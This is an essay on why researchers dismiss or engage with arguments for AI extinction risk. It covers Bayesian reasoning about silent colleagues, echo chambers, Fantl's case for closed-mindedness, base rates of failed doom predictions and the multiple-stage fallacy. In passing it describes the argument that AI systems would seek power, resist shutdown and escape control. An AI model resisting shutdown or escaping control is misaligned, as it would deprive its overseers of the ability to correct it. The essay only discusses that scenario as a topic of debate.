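AI researchers have embarrassed their field by promising thinking machines, so they have an understandable reason to keep their distance from people who still expect such machines. One way to do so is to insist on experiments. Krueger notes that no safe experiment can definitively show whether an AI system would kill everyone, and that people often dismiss the concern for this reason. Hamilton was right to ask for a test. But the same standard would also rule out the confident claim that no AI system will ever kill everyone, since no safe experiment can establish that either.

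Krueger's account is one researcher's recollection of his colleagues, and he is worried about AI himself. Field's survey partly supports him, since most of the researchers who responded knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence". Gates's interviews with researchers suggest that culture isn't the whole explanation, because many still rejected the argument, and gave reasons, after hearing it in a private conversation.

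In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers observed that academics had mostly ignored the intelligence explosion, the idea of runaway machine self-improvement that the statistician I. J. Good had set out in 1965. Chalmers thought the idea ought to interest philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but they had left the discussion to internet forums, popular books and workshops at an independent institute. He suggested that its "highly speculative flavor" might explain the resistance.

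Philosophers don't generally mind speculation, so that can't be the full explanation for them. Chalmers, for example, is best known for an argument about zombies that behave exactly like people but have no consciousness. The idea's origin outside the universities probably mattered more. Chalmers put it into a form that philosophers are used to, with numbered premises. A simplified version is that there will be AI as intelligent as humans, then AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will lead to AI far beyond human intelligence. He argued that setting out the premises shows opponents what they have to deny.

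Many academics then responded to Chalmers's article. *The Singularity: A Reply* acknowledges 26 contributions to a symposium on it, some of which discussed it in detail. So academics were willing to discuss the argument once a famous philosopher had published it in a journal and they had somewhere to publish a reply. This suggests that the earlier silence was partly due to where the idea came from, though a symposium attracts replies that an ordinary article would not, and the replies don't show that the argument was good. The silence wasn't complete, since Chalmers mentions a few academics who had written about the idea, and symposia on superintelligent machines that Douglas Hofstadter organized at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

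### What an answer costs

Everyone would benefit from a careful answer to an argument for AI risk, but whoever writes it bears the whole burden, so it is sensible for each researcher to leave the job to somebody else. A computer scientist who thinks she could refute an argument published on a forum might need a month to do it properly. A journal's reviewers may then ask why the field needs a refutation of something nobody in the field has claimed. If she succeeds, she gets little credit for showing her colleagues that they were right all along. If she finds that the argument is better than she expected, she has to decide whether to tell them.

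Being associated with AI risk may harm a person's reputation and job prospects. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an article about divisions among people who work on the harms of AI, quotes a complaint about "a taboo that you'll be mocked and treated like a crazy person", with consequences for one's job prospects. This is one person's description, but the article also leaves out some references and the names of people who commented on the draft, in both cases because of "the sensitivity of the topic". That caution suggests that people do fear for their reputations, though the missing references also prevent readers from checking some of the article's charges.

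### Ten silent researchers

Before 2012, Krueger already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown. He set it aside because he assumed that "researchers must have good reasons not to be worried". An example with invented numbers shows how everyone in a department could come to assume this about their colleagues.

Ten researchers have all heard of an argument that AI is dangerous, but none of them has read it. Each starts out thinking that the argument is as likely to be sound as not. Each also assumes that the other nine keep up with such things. If the argument were sound, she reasons, each of them would have had a 30 percent chance of noticing and saying so, and if it were unsound, none of them would have defended it. Nobody has said anything. The chance of nine people staying silent about a sound argument would be 0.7 multiplied by itself nine times, or about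 4 percent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the argument is sound is now

0.5 × 0.04 / (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.04

All ten researchers are now about 96 percent sure that the argument is unsound, although none of them has looked at it. A student who asks around the department will find ten experts who agree, and will probably be even surer than they are.

Each researcher has applied the rule correctly to a false assumption about her colleagues. The result depends heavily on that assumption:

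| What she assumes about the other nine | Chance of their silence if the argument is sound | Her probability that it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Each had a 30% chance of speaking up | 4% | 4% |
| There is an even chance that none of them has read it; otherwise as above | 52% | 34% |
| None of them has read it | 100% | 50% |

So even a moderate suspicion that nobody has read the argument should keep her from becoming confident. She has good reason to suspect this, because she hasn't read it herself and has also said nothing to the others. Suppose one colleague admits that he never read it. If she only counts eight silent people instead of nine, her probability rises from 4 to 5 percent. It should rise further, because his admission makes it more likely that the others were silent for the same reason.

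Relying on colleagues can be reasonable. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) points out in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that most scientists who accept climate change have never analyzed the data. Their agreement is still some evidence, because they have good reasons to trust the specialists who did. The department of ten has no such specialists. The field of AI risk once lacked them too, but some skeptics have now studied the argument and published their objections, so a researcher who relies on her colleagues could ask which of these objections they have in mind.

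### Bubbles, echo chambers and warnings about the other side

The ten researchers resemble what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble, a group that leaves out relevant information or arguments, often by accident. His example is someone whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. They keep him well informed about opera and ballet, but he could miss that his country is sliding into fascism. Telling the members of a bubble what they have missed can burst it.

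Nguyen uses his other term, echo chamber, for a community whose members actively distrust outsiders and place unusually high trust in one another. To belong, a person has to accept some core beliefs, including reasons for the distrust. Members may constantly hear the other side's arguments, but they have already learned not to believe the people who make them, so hearing more can make them more confident in their own beliefs. Nguyen thinks he has seen echo chambers form around opposition to vaccines, particular diets, liberal activism, CrossFit and some academic subdisciplines.

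Evidential pre-emption is one way to keep outsiders from being believed. Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, defines it as making a claim while warning the listener that others will try to persuade them of the contrary. He argues that a listener with good reason to accept the claim also has good reason to accept the warning. When opponents later say what the listener was told they would say, their statements no longer count for much as evidence against the claim.

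Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI risk is serious. She expects a certain professor to deny it with 90 percent probability if it isn't serious and 30 percent if it is. When he denies it, her estimate should fall to 25 percent. But if a friend has convinced her that the professor would deny it 90 percent of the time in either case, because his grants depend on it, his denial leaves her estimate at 50 percent. The friend also seems to have made a correct prediction, so she may trust the friend more next time, even though anyone who knew the professor was skeptical could have predicted the same thing.

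The warning changes the listener's estimate only because she believes it. Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, bases his objection to Begby on this. He imagines asking a passerby whether the US Supreme Court was right to overturn *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. The passerby says it was wrong and warns that others will say it was right. If the next passerby does say so, it would be absurd to ignore him, or to trust the first one more for having predicted it. A professor of constitutional law who gave the same warning would deserve more trust for her expertise, not for the warning, which still wouldn't justify ignoring an equally eminent professor who disagreed.

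Butzer seems right that the warning adds nothing unless the listener has an independent reason to trust the person giving it. Where each side has qualified researchers, as on AI, listeners should therefore give little weight to "they will tell you otherwise." If a listener can check an argument herself, a warning can only discourage her from doing so, not weaken the argument. Telling an audience what opponents will say and then explaining what is wrong with it is different, because the audience can assess the explanation. Shapira's list of skeptical objections is pre-emption if he only uses it to recognize and label his opponents, and ordinary argument if he answers the objections.

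People who fall for pre-emption need not be foolish. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that groups can polarize and form echo chambers even when all their members are rational, though this often harms the group's collective rationality.

### The rift between AI ethics and AI safety

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and many people who work on AI policy objected. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes the conflict the letter exposed between researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers, and researchers in AI safety, who worry most about losing control of powerful systems. The article calls the stereotypes of the two groups "Ethics" and "Alignment" and explains at length why they are caricatures.

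People in AI safety and people in AI ethics each complain that the other side won't engage. According to the article, people in AI safety have called the ethicists' concerns dumb, or merely a fight about status. People in AI ethics have called the fear of extinction a fetish, pseudo-religious and "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. They also suspect that wealthy people dwell on extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. The safety researchers reply that these are insults instead of arguments, and that working only on today's harms could be like rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

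These insults discredit outsiders in the way Nguyen describes, but the two groups don't fit the rest of his definition. Neither requires its members to distrust the other, and members of each disagree a good deal among themselves. The groups overlap, and many people in both want better relations. According to the article, their members come from different disciplines and in many cases "have not substantively interacted". They sound more like two bubbles whose members have begun to distrust each other.

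Meetings between AI safety researchers and AI ethicists don't always help. The article gives a secondhand account of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. Such direct questions may be common in AI safety, but the ethicists felt interrogated and came away more distrustful and less likely to engage. Because the account is secondhand, it's hard to know how often this happens. The article also mentions friendlier attempts, including a workshop at Stanford and informal sessions alongside an ethics conference.

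Evidential pre-emption fits the dispute better. The paper says that talk of extinction helps technology companies attract staff and investment and shape regulation. A listener who expects such talk for that reason may treat the next warning as corporate strategy, whatever its content. Likewise, a safety researcher who expects ethicists to sneer may stop reading a critical paper at the first sneer and miss the objection after it.

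According to the article, the groups' main disagreement is arguably over how likely uncontrollable AI is. The ethicists think the probability is negligible for the foreseeable future, while the safety researchers think such systems are coming if technology continues to develop. Much of the distrust follows from this disagreement. People who keep talking about the danger seem to have some other motive to those who are sure it is negligible, while those who are sure it is grave see refusing to discuss it as reckless. More civility would help the two groups talk, but they would still disagree about the probability.

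### The charge that AI safety is insular

Skeptics say that people who worry about AI are just as unwilling to hear outside arguments. The economist Tyler Cowen made this charge shortly after the pause letter, in a blog post called *Thursday assorted links*. Scott Alexander had just criticized one of his essays. Cowen called the criticism "a gross misrepresentation" and said Alexander had ignored his appeal to history, his point that AI development was happening anyway, and his concern about China. He wrote that people who worry about AI need to "radically expand the kinds of arguments they are able to process", and asked why no clergy, politicians or historians had signed the letter.

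Engaging with an argument starts with restating it accurately, so if Alexander did misrepresent the essay, Cowen was entitled to complain. Cowen is also right that people worried about AI risk tend to prefer arguments in numbered premises, which are easier for a philosopher to write than for a historian. A historian who distrusts predictions of catastrophe because so many have failed may not be able to say which premise is false, but she doesn't have to, since she can doubt each of them somewhat. People worried about AI risk could help her express her doubt in those terms, and then ask whether the failed predictions resemble this one.

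Cowen argues that AI already exists in many institutions, that China won't stop, and that Washington won't ban a popular and useful product. If he is right, a pause is a poor plan, but these points don't count against the risk. One premise of the argument for AI risk is that people may fail to prevent the danger, and these points support that premise.

The charge also concerns how the community forms. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that critics see the safety side as homogeneous, well organized and effective at recruiting college students. Nguyen explains why this could matter even if everyone is honest. If a man who believes in the paleo diet chooses which advisers to trust because they believe in it too, he learns very little from their agreement, even if each reached the belief independently, because he would have left out anyone who disagreed. A research group that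 recruits people who already fear AI should discount its members' agreement for the same reason, as should a university department that hires people who find the subject silly.

Defenders can reply that they built their own forums because universities weren't interested, and Chalmers's account supports them. But they still missed the criticism that outsiders would have provided, and the universities' lack of interest doesn't excuse the defenders' own boundary work. When Yampolskiy calls most AI researchers the wrong experts to ask about AI risk, he is doing much the same as the Edinburgh anatomists, who said that only specialists could judge claims about the brain.

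### The employees' letter of 2026

South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that in 2024 some current and former employees complained that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns outside their companies. If an agreement forbids people to speak, they are nearly as likely to be silent when they are worried as when they aren't, so their silence tells outsiders little about the danger. For years before the letter, outsiders could reason about AI companies as the ten researchers reasoned about one another, assuming that the people building the technology would speak up if the danger were real.

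Employees may also stay quiet because they don't know what their colleagues think. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* covers a protest about military uses of AI. The signers said officials were trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, including that of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 and mentioned Jakub Pachocki,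 OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signers.

The letter shows that at least some of the people building AI see reason to prepare for a slowdown. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Employees of those companies who signed were therefore agreeing with their bosses, which takes less courage than contradicting them. The request is also mild enough that someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign it. Those who didn't sign don't necessarily disagree, since some may have been busy, cautious or unaware of the letter.

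A sudden burst of signatures can occur without a sudden change in opinion. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how small differences between people can have large effects on a crowd. Suppose one employee will sign a letter alone, another will sign once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, up to the tenth once nine have. All ten will sign. If the second employee had wanted to see two names instead of one, only the first would have signed, even though the group's opinions would have been almost unchanged.

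By October, thezvi was describing a "preference cascade", in which people voice views they had kept private as they see others do the same. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had drawn wide attention, another resignation followed, and the New York City Council heard a day of testimony. OpenAI also fired three safety employees. Whatever the reason, the firings can't have reassured colleagues who were deciding whether to speak.

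In 2023 Cowen wrote that there was remarkably little panic about advanced AI in Washington, and that this wouldn't change if everyone there read all the blog posts about it. By July 2026 Altman was telling reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development. Cowen may have been right about the blog posts, since more powerful models and the testimony of people inside the companies probably did more to bring about those talks. But neither the letter nor Altman's remarks increased the credit a skeptical academic would get for answering the argument.

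## When it is reasonable to reject an argument without answering it

A computer scientist who needs a month to answer one argument properly can answer at most twelve a year, and she will hear far more than that. Physicists get letters claiming to prove Einstein wrong, and doctors get letters claiming that drug companies have hidden cures. A physicist who throws one of these letters away after reading a page has dismissed it without saying which step fails, but hardly anyone would call her unreasonable. Skeptics about AI risk can say they are doing the same thing. The strength of this defense depends on what they can tell about the argument before studying it, and on what they then say about it in public.

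### Eight quick tests

Krueger's 2019 post *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* makes this defense on behalf of his colleagues, although he is worried about AI himself. Even giving an idea "the time of day" costs something, he writes, so people have to choose what to consider by heuristics, quick rules that are usually right. He also warns about privileging the hypothesis, the mistake of taking one possibility seriously out of thousands only because somebody happened to bring it up. At first glance, he says, people who warn about AI can look like people who think the earth is flat, because their case fails eight good heuristics:

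- The people raising the alarm are outsiders such as Elon Musk.
- Every new technology has had its prophets of doom, and the world got better.
- Nobody can explain concretely how the disaster would happen.
- The idea comes from science fiction.
- No test could show it to be false.
- The prediction is extreme, and reality is usually more boring.
- It doesn't fit a researcher's own experience of AI systems, which are "dumb as doorknobs".
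- It is too far off for anyone to foresee the specific problems.

Krueger wrote these dismissals in the voice of someone who barely knew the arguments, and he noted that some rest on factual mistakes. For example, several AI experts had already said they were worried. The idea didn't originate in Hollywood either. According to the LessWrong comments on Krueger's list, I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that an intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". The remark about doorknobs is also out of date.

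The other heuristics have held up better. The editor of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, found six of the eight compelling even after learning the arguments, all except the ones about outsiders and Hollywood. Another commenter had stayed out of AI safety for years over the problem with testing, because good work is much harder to do without feedback. That is a sensible reason to choose another research topic but a worse reason to think the danger isn't real, since claims about the future always come before the evidence that would settle them. The commenter's example was the claim that lamb's blood on your door tonight will save your child, which you have to act on or ignore before you can find out whether it is true.

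A senior safety researcher complained that some of the heuristics were written as straw men, and said that posts like Krueger's discouraged the researcher from joining such discussions. The complaint is fair, but the crude versions show how a heuristic can go wrong. "No expert believes this" is an excellent reason to stop reading if it is true, but anyone who relies on it should first check whether it is, which takes only a few minutes.

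Krueger thinks machine learning researchers shouldn't refuse to consider AI risk once someone they respect makes a good case for it. He is unsure whether they need to consider it if they have only seen headlines about Musk. This seems about right, because a respected colleague has presumably rejected many bad arguments, which makes her recommendation better evidence than a headline.

### When a convincing argument is probably wrong

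Reading the argument doesn't always settle the matter either. In his essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around collisions and near misses between planets. Velikovsky convinced him, then Velikovsky's critics did, and then the replies to the critics did. Alexander concluded that in subjects like this one, his feeling of being convinced was almost no evidence that an argument was right, and that he would do better to ignore it and keep believing the historians. The title borrows psychologists' term for an animal that stops trying to escape because nothing it did before worked. A reader can similarly give up on judging certain arguments, and Alexander thinks this is often wise.

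Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that 1 in 200 arguments of some kind is sound, and that a reader finds 80 percent of the sound ones convincing and 20 percent of the unsound ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a convincing argument is sound is

0.8 × 0.005 / (0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.995) ≈ 0.02

This reader can say "I can't find anything wrong with it, and I still don't believe it" without being stubborn. If 1 in 10 such arguments is sound, the chance is about 31 percent. The table adds a more careful reader, whom only 5 percent of unsound arguments convince:

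| Share of such arguments that are sound | Chance that a convincing one is sound, ordinary reader | Same, careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 2% | 7% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 64% |
| 1 in 2 | 80% | 94% |

Whether it is reasonable to reject an argument without answering it therefore depends mostly on how common sound arguments of that kind are and how well the reader can judge them. Alexander restricts his rule to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. An AI researcher can't easily claim to be unable to judge arguments about AI, although she might claim this about the parts that come from philosophy or economics.

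The 2 percent is also the chance that the argument is sound, not the chance that its conclusion is true. A reader who rejects the argument as unsound should return to whatever she believed before reading it. If she thought AI had a 5 percent chance of ending badly, she should still think 5 percent.

### Knowing that there is a flaw without finding it

Here is a proof that 2 equals 1. Let a and b be equal nonzero numbers. Then a² = ab. Subtracting b² from both sides gives a² − b² = ab − b², which factors into (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Canceling (a − b) leaves a + b = b. Since a and b are equal, 2b = b, and so 2 = 1.

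A well-known false proof that 1 = 2 cancels a − b from both sides of an equation when a equals b, which means dividing by zero. Someone who can't find this mistake still knows that the proof contains one. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that the same can be true of arguments about politics, religion and science. He opens with a 2016 lecture in which the philosopher Richard Swinburne argued that gay sex is morally wrong. When others objected, Swinburne's defenders replied that the critics had never addressed his arguments, a complaint that people worried about AI would recognize. Fantl thinks that people often have no duty to address the arguments they reject.

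Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" if you have spent time on it, find each step compelling and can't expose a flaw. He argues that you can still know its conclusion is false, starting from what he calls the Principle of Modesty. On any controversial question, clever people are trying to build convincing arguments for the wrong answer, and some will use methods that a layperson can't judge. So if you know the right answer, you should expect that an apparently flawless argument against it could easily exist. Coming across one shouldn't surprise you much, and unsurprising evidence shouldn't change your mind much. Fantl asks whether it would be more surprising that he is wrong about something he has good evidence for or that somebody clever has fooled him, and answers that the latter "happens—at least to me—all the time."

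He compares this to a murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer has no idea how they got there, and the evidence might convince a jury, but he still knows that he did it.

Fantl also argues that if you know an argument is misleading, you shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly, because you would have to be willing to lose confidence in something true. *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, a later summary of the book, applies this to the claim that Lee Harvey Oswald acted under orders when he shot President Kennedy. Fantl thinks engaging with a closed mind is often bad too, because you either admit that nothing will change your mind, which makes the conversation pointless, or pretend otherwise, which is manipulative. On this view, a skeptic who declines a debate about AI may be more honest than one who takes part with no intention of listening.

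This applies only to people who *know* the conclusion is false. The murderer remembers committing the murder, but a skeptic about AI risk has no comparable evidence that machines more capable than people will be safe, since nobody has ever built one. He may feel that extinction by AI is obviously absurd, and Fantl thinks such a feeling can sometimes be a source of knowledge, for instance when it sums up a lifetime of experience. But the skeptic's experience doesn't include superintelligent machines.

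Fantl also thinks that an argument threatens your knowledge more if you have the expertise to judge it, because then it would be surprising for a bad argument to fool you. On his view, an argument about AI risk would threaten a computer scientist's knowledge more than her neighbor's. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes knowledge safer. So does Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, which describes a novice and an expert who both know something and then meet the same apparently flawless argument against it. On Fantl's account, the expert loses her knowledge because she is more surprised, while the novice seems to keep his, even though he can see that the expert has changed her mind. The reviewer finds this absurd, and it seems a serious problem for Fantl's view.

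The reviewer has a better explanation of why amateurs may ignore some arguments. The logician Graham Priest argues that some contradictions are true. Most people who read him couldn't say where he goes wrong, but they can safely disbelieve him because they know that most logicians have considered his argument and rejected it. Without that knowledge they would have to be less sure. A skeptic could use the same defense if many experts in the field had studied the case for AI risk and rejected it. The defense is weaker in AI because about half the researchers who answered the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more.

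### The dogmatism paradox

A puzzle that the philosopher Gilbert Harman published in 1973, and credited to Saul Kripke, seems to allow people to ignore far more than Fantl does. It goes like this:

1. I know that Tom stole the book.
2. If Tom stole the book, any evidence that he didn't is misleading.
3. So I know that any evidence that he didn't is misleading.
4. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
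5. So I should disregard all future evidence that Tom is innocent.

Each step looks plausible, but the conclusion would let anyone who knows something ignore all later evidence against it. The standard solution, proposed by Harman, is that new evidence can destroy the knowledge in the first step. Suppose I am 98 percent sure that Tom did it, and this is enough to count as knowing. A witness then says that Tom was abroad, which she would be ten times as likely to say if he were innocent as if he were guilty. The odds of his guilt fall from 49:1 to 4.9:1, a probability of about 83 percent. I no longer know that he did it, so I no longer know that the witness is misleading, and I have no excuse for ignoring her.

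Fantl accepts this solution and thinks it leaves room for his own view. Nobody expected a witness to say that Tom was abroad, but people do expect clever arguments on both sides of a controversy. Suppose clever people would produce a convincing case for AI risk 99 percent of the time if the risk were real and 90 percent of the time if it weren't. Learning that such a case exists should then raise a 2 percent estimate only to 2.2 percent. The arithmetic is right, but it accounts only for the existence of a convincing case. A reader who learns the details of the case may find evidence she didn't expect.

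Harman's solution also doesn't address people who make sure they never hear the witness. They keep their knowledge, and by Fantl's principles they may even be right not to listen. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this "ostrich epistemology", in which one gets knowledge and then hides.

Many skeptics did consider the argument once, perhaps when Bostrom's book came out in 2014. Their situation resembles an example of Ballantyne's that Fantl discusses. Fifteen years ago you thought hard about an economic question and had good answers to the objections, but then work and family took over. A quick search now turns up thousands of articles you haven't read, some of which challenge your view. Your old reasoning still seems right to you, but Ballantyne thinks it is usually no longer rational to hold the belief as you did. Fantl is more optimistic, but his examples are beliefs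 such as that the Holocaust happened and that vaccines don't cause autism. An opinion about AI from 2014 looks much more like the belief about economics than like these.

### The record of failed predictions

A person who knows nothing about an argument can still ask how often similar ones have been right. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the dangers that people within living memory have expected to end civilization. It dates the popular version of this fear to the end of the First World War, after which the fear appeared widely, even in a 1932 book about metals and mining. *The doomers were right* mentions older and milder alarms, such as Socrates's worry that books would ruin people's memories, and reports that Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and skeptic, has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee.

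Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Eight false alarms in a row leave a 1 in 10 chance that the next alarm is real, and 198 leave a 1 in 200 chance. These happen to be the two rates in Alexander's problem, so a skeptic who counts only the great apocalypses gets a much higher probability than one who also counts alarms about coffee and television.

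*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a skeptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that because humanity has never gone extinct, the base rate for extinction is zero and any estimate "ought to start from zero". Taken literally, this can't be right, because under Bayes' rule a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Someone who started there would remain certain of survival even as the disaster happened. The post makes a better point when it cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that forecasts quickly become less accurate the further ahead they look, and concludes that predictions more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. But if so, nobody can confidently predict that AI will be safe in 2050 either.

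The record of extinction predictions can also mislead, because nobody would survive to count a correct one. Suppose a hundred inhabited planets each face five dangers in turn. If each danger has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone on a planet, about 33 planets will survive all five. If the chance is 1 percent, about 95 will. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet will find five warnings and no extinction, so they can't tell from that record whether their ancestors were safe or lucky.

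Our survival may still be evidence that the dangers were small. Someone who started out thinking large and small dangers equally likely could reason that she had a better chance of being alive if the dangers were small, and so become about 74 percent confident that they were. Philosophers disagree about whether people may use their own existence as evidence in this way. The problem also affects only predictions that everyone would die. Plenty of people would have survived mass starvation, resource wars or the collapse of society, and most predictions of those disasters failed too. Concerned people can't explain away these failures, which should make anyone more suspicious of the next person who predicts catastrophe.

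Even so, deciding which past predictions failed takes judgment. After 1918 some writers predicted that bombers would destroy whole cities and civilization with them. They were right about the bombing, but civilization survived. Warnings that people act on also look like false alarms afterwards. *Palladium* itself concedes that the reasoning behind each prediction should be judged apart from the trend.

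The bigger difficulty is choosing which trend to judge by. A skeptic puts AI among the new technologies that frightened people, nearly all of which turned out well. A concerned person may put it among encounters between a more powerful group and a weaker one, which have often gone badly for the weaker one, or among dangers that a technology's leading researchers warned about. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and no formula solves it. A sensible precaution is to try several classes and see whether the answer changes. The letter about Einstein looks hopeless in every class anyone would think of. The case for AI risk looks poor in some and rather good in others, so a person who rejects it on its class alone has mostly decided by choosing the class.

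### Multiplying uncertain steps

Steven Pinker's complaint about long chains of dubious assumptions can be put mathematically. If an argument needs six independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. At 50 percent each, it is below 2 percent. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* lists some of the steps in the case for AI risk: people can create superintelligence, it escapes control, it is centralized, it becomes an agent, and it decides to destroy humanity.

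Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct, but it is easy to include steps the argument doesn't need. The usual argument for AI risk doesn't require the AI to decide to destroy humanity, since it could do so as a side effect, and it doesn't require a single system to hold all the power. Each unnecessary step given a probability of 80 percent lowers the result by a fifth.

The steps may also stand or fall together. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control, in which case each of the six steps is 95 percent likely, and an even chance that it is easy, in which case each is 65 percent likely. Every step then has an 80 percent chance overall, just as before. But the chance that all six are right is

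0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.65⁶ ≈ 0.41

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps are true, which people find hard to imagine. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. He gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50 percent each, Trump's chance of winning was about 2 percent. Trump won. One win doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so 50 percent is too low for the fifth.

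A disaster can also happen in more than one way. Suppose three routes to it share a first step, such as somebody building superintelligence, and each route then needs five further steps of its own. If every step is 80 percent likely and the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 56 percent. A single step can also happen in more than one way. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives three reasons, as part of the argument it goes on to criticize, to expect that superhuman systems would pursue goals: such systems are useful, training may produce them by accident, and systems with weak goals may develop stronger ones. If each reason had a 40 percent chance of being enough, and they were independent, the chance that at least one was enough would be about 78 percent.

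None of these replies shows that the risk is high, because the 80 percent figures are as invented as the other numbers. A skeptic who thinks each step is 30 percent likely will get a small number however the steps depend on each other. But he then has to engage with the argument to explain why each step is 30 percent likely.

### What a 2 percent chance is worth

Suppose the skeptic is right that the argument has only a 2 percent chance of being sound. Suppose also that, if it is sound, AI has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a serious research effort has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing this. The effort would then save an average of 16,000 lives (0.02 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 8 billion). Governments spend a great deal on road safety measures that save fewer lives. Huw Price makes a similar point by comparing AI risk with commercial aviation, where people take much smaller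 chances seriously.

Krueger mentions the usual objection, Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people. However little you believe him, he can always raise the number until handing over the wallet seems worth it. A person who lets high stakes excuse low probabilities will therefore give in to whoever makes the most extravagant threat. This is a good reason not to investigate every threat, but 2 percent is far higher than the odds that the mugger is telling the truth, and far higher than the odds most people would give the letter about Einstein.

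Investigation is worthwhile only if the result could change what people do. A commenter on *Red teaming existential risk from AI* imagines a 10 percent chance that another planet will hit the earth within ten years, and asks what policy could follow from that, such as building "interstellar lifeboats". The point is sound, but unlike a stray planet, AI is made by people, who could make it more slowly.

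High stakes also don't oblige everyone to investigate, so a biologist who has never read about AI risk has done nothing wrong. If a reader finds a fifth of all bad arguments convincing, other people would learn little from her spending another afternoon reading. It is enough that some capable people investigate and that everyone else can find out what they concluded.

### From not reading to giving a verdict

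A biologist can reasonably decline to read about AI risk because she guesses that her time is better spent elsewhere. That guess doesn't justify telling a journalist that the idea is nonsense. Newspaper readers will assume that she has considered the idea and found a mistake, and they may add her to the list of experts who reject it. If she says instead that she hasn't looked into it, they will know not to treat her answer as evidence about AI.

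Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains how a novice should treat such verdicts when two experts disagree and she can't judge the subject herself. He suggests five kinds of evidence for choosing between them: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

Numbers are less useful than they seem, for a reason Goldman states exactly. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and a novice then learns that Y believes it too. Y's agreement adds something only if

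P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false)

A guru's follower fails this condition because he will agree with the guru whether or not the guru is right. A thousand followers therefore count for no more than the guru alone. Y meets the condition if he reached the belief independently, or if he listened to X's reasons, looked for problems X had missed, and would have objected if he had found one.

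A verdict based on a quick heuristic is little help in judging whether an argument is sound. A professor who rejects everything that sounds like science fiction would reject the case for AI risk whether or not it was sound. A novice can therefore learn from his opinion only that the case sounds like science fiction, which she could notice herself. The same problem applies to someone who accepts the case because everyone at his company does.

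Goldman notes that a novice who can't judge what either of two experts says may still notice that one always has an answer to the other's evidence and the other never does. He calls this dialectical superiority and thinks it is some sign of greater expertise, though he warns that quick and polished speakers can fake it. Skeptics who don't answer the argument for AI risk don't show novices this sign, and a novice who sees only one side answering objections may reasonably lean toward that side, even when the skeptics are right.

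The other criteria don't clearly favor either side. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both worry about AI risk, so the two sides are matched on credentials at that level. Interests can distort research. Goldman cites a study of reports on cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. But AI researchers have interests on both sides.

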